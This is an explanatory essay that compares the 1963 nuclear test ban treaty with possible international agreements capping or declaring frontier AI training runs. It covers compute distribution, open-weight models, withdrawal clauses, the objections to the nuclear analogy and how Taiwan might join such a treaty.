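Few governments outside the United States and China could match the leading models by training their own. Epoch AI finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows the two countries accounting for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

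The remaining 18 per cent, held by other countries, may still equal about three million H100 chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, 1,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues would ban all training above that level, which many governments and companies outside a treaty could cross. Far fewer could assemble the 100,000 chips needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

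A country can also train a model without its own chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). If a Gulf state stayed outside a treaty, an American or Chinese company could train there, unless the treaty bound companies wherever they operated.

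Copying is the larger difference from 1963. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available for training. The true gap could be longer, because laboratories may reach each level well before they release a model.

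On any of these measures, a government that refused to sign could download a model less than a year behind the best public ones. France and China, by contrast, trailed the superpowers by about fifteen years in hydrogen bombs. But downloading a model would not give that government the chips to train a better one, so it would depend on someone else for the next version.

For now, a company that publishes a model holdouts can use is likely to be based in one of the treaty's founding countries. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is Chinese, and Amazon is American. The 1963 founders promised not to help anyone else carry out a forbidden test. If an AI treaty did not mention publishing models, the founders' own companies could supply every country that refused to join.

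How much a holdout with a copied model matters depends on what an AI treaty is for. The holdout would not defeat the purpose of a treaty whose founders only promised to warn each other about large training runs. But if the founders stopped their own progress, the holdout could begin to catch up.

### What would move into the space left unlimited?

After 1963 weapons development continued underground, but most of the fallout stopped. AI developers would have several similar ways round a limit on training compute:

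- **Running models for longer.** A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it do more calculation when someone uses it. Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without another training run.
- **Better methods and data.** These make a fixed limit less strict each year. The Stanford report describes a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, than Grok 4. It matches Grok 4 on several tests because its developers removed duplicates from its training data and chose the data more carefully.
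- **Splitting the work.** Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵, stop, and later train it further with the same amount. Neither stage crosses the limit, but the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶. The developer could also divide the work between companies or countries.

A rule that adds up all the training behind one model would address the simplest kind of splitting. The other two kinds are harder to address because they are also ordinary, useful engineering that few governments would want to ban.

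Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the danger from fallout, because that danger depended on where a bomb went off. Switching from more training compute to better methods would not reduce the danger from AI in the same way, since a very capable system is equally dangerous whichever its developer used. A duty to declare large training runs might survive the switch for a few years, but the declarations would cover less and less of what governments wanted to know.

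### Who would have to obey?

Kennedy could stop American tests in the atmosphere by ordering his own officials to end them. An AI agreement would need laws that bind companies. Daley lists laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers among those who would carry out the agreement, and each has its own secrets and reasons to resist.

AI compute is easier to regulate because a few companies hold most of it. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The American government could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute by regulating five companies. Regulating only the best-known AI developers would be a mistake because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to them.

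Treaties have applied to private industry before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, visit commercial chemical plants. But Wasil and colleagues also report that the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. AI companies would have the same objection, and they would have a great deal of money to spend on pressing it.

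### How would a party leave?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states should relax or leave a treaty that caps training compute. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined but some less capable states have not.

| | 1963 treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the cap |
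| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Three months | Four months |
| Outsiders in mind | France and China | A state that obtains enough chips for a run at the limit |

Finke's withdrawal clause is very similar to the 1963 treaty's. Two of the other treaties he surveys, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and START of 1991, use the same words about extraordinary events that Harriman and Gromyko settled on in July 1963. Like Harriman and Gromyko, he includes the clause because of outsiders, and he would leave it out if none had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

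The four-month notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the treaty has just bought the chips and is starting to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. If construction became faster, a four-month notice period would be too long.

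The notice period is also longer relative to the gap between the rivals than it was in 1963. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so four months' notice is more than half of that lead. In 1963, three months' notice hardly mattered because the states were years apart. A government that feared falling behind might cheat during the notice period or ignore it.

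The five-year limit has no counterpart in the 1963 treaty. The treaty's founders expected the air to be worth protecting for ever, whereas a cap on AI also gives up benefits, and most of its supporters want to lift it once AI is safe. Finke proposes an organisation that would spend the five years working out how to tell when AI is safe. He acknowledges that a fixed end date could let companies spend the last year preparing to race.

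### Do nuclear analogies mislead?

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some critics think comparisons with old treaties do more harm than good because they distract governments from designing new rules for a new technology. He also sees real differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments tightly control nuclear weapons, while companies build AI, others can easily copy much of it, and it affects nearly every part of society. He still thinks arms control has useful lessons, such as starting with small steps that reduce risk and that a rival can reciprocate.

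A second complaint is that people who use the analogy get the Cold War wrong. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter published after the first American and Chinese talks in 2024, disputes that the superpowers settled into a stable balance after the Cuban missile crisis, because new weapons and strategies kept upsetting it. The article says that a new military capability then took about a decade to reach the battlefield, while new AI capabilities arrive every few months. It calls the idea that either side would restrain itself before progress levels off "absurd", though it sees some use in talking.

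Daley's reservation is probably the most serious. He calls his use of the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because some nuclear treaties rested on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rival about anything. In 1963 neither superpower expected another series of atmospheric tests to win the Cold War.

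These objections count against using the 1963 treaty to predict that Washington and Beijing will agree, but less so against using it to study what a treaty's clauses would do if both governments wanted one.

### An example: declaring large training runs

In this invented example, the United States and China agree on a treaty that requires any developer to declare a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to both governments 30 days before starting. They then open the treaty to all states. Its central rule resembles Daley's, but the rest is inference from the 1963 text, and no government has proposed it.

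The AI agreement has two founders, instead of the test ban's three. This makes drafting simpler, but leaves no third country to suggest compromises when the two disagree, as Britain often did in the test ban talks. The founders also have to agree on what counts as one training run, because otherwise companies could split their training into smaller runs to avoid declaring it.

As in 1963, the AI treaty needs no ratifications except its founders' to enter into force, so no other state can delay it. But ratification alone would not make companies declare anything. The treaty should take effect only when both governments have confirmed that their laws requiring declarations are in place. Otherwise, one country's developers would have to reveal their plans before the other's.

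**Amendment.** Under the 1963 rule, a new threshold in a treaty with 100 parties would need the votes and then the ratifications of 51, including both founders. That is far too slow for a number that might need changing every year. The 1991 amendment conference opened 21 months after enough governments had asked for it, three times the lead that Finke assumes. The founders could instead put the threshold in an annex and change it by joint decision, giving other members 60 days to opt out. This would be quicker, but later members would have even less say than under the 1963 rule, and either founder could still block a change.

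A party may withdraw on three months' notice. A large undeclared run in a country outside the treaty would be a clear reason to leave, much as a French or Chinese test would have been under the 1963 treaty. Leaving does less damage than it would under a cap, since the party gains only the right to keep its runs secret. Its notice would also warn the other side that something was coming.

**Accession.** Most governments have no training runs of this size to declare, so they could join without giving up much, as most did in 1963. The founders would care most about countries with large data centres, such as the Gulf states, and about Taiwan.

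The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, so its production records would be among the best ways to check how many chips each country has. In 1963 Taiwan could join the treaty through Washington, which recognised its government. If the depositaries were now Washington and Beijing, Taiwan could not join through either, because neither recognises it as a state. Making the UN Secretary-General the depositary would not help, since the United Nations does not recognise Taiwan either.

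Beijing might say that its own signature covered Taiwan. Taiwan's government would reject that, and it controls the factories. The founders would have other ways to bring Taiwan in:

- They could open the treaty to "states and authorities", much as the United States proposed for the test ban in 1960. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", so Beijing has accepted a formula of this kind before.
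- Taiwan could promise publicly to follow the rules without joining, as Hailsham suggested in Moscow for unrecognised governments. It would have the duties of a member but no vote.
- The American government could require the companies that order chips from TSMC to report how many they receive. Taiwan would not have to sign anything, but China would have to trust figures collected by its rival.

The first option gives the firmest commitment, and the third is probably the easiest to arrange. In 1963 the founders could leave Taiwan's position vague because Taiwan had no bomb to test. In an AI agreement, the count of chips would depend on Taiwan's position, so the founders would need to settle it before opening the treaty to other states.
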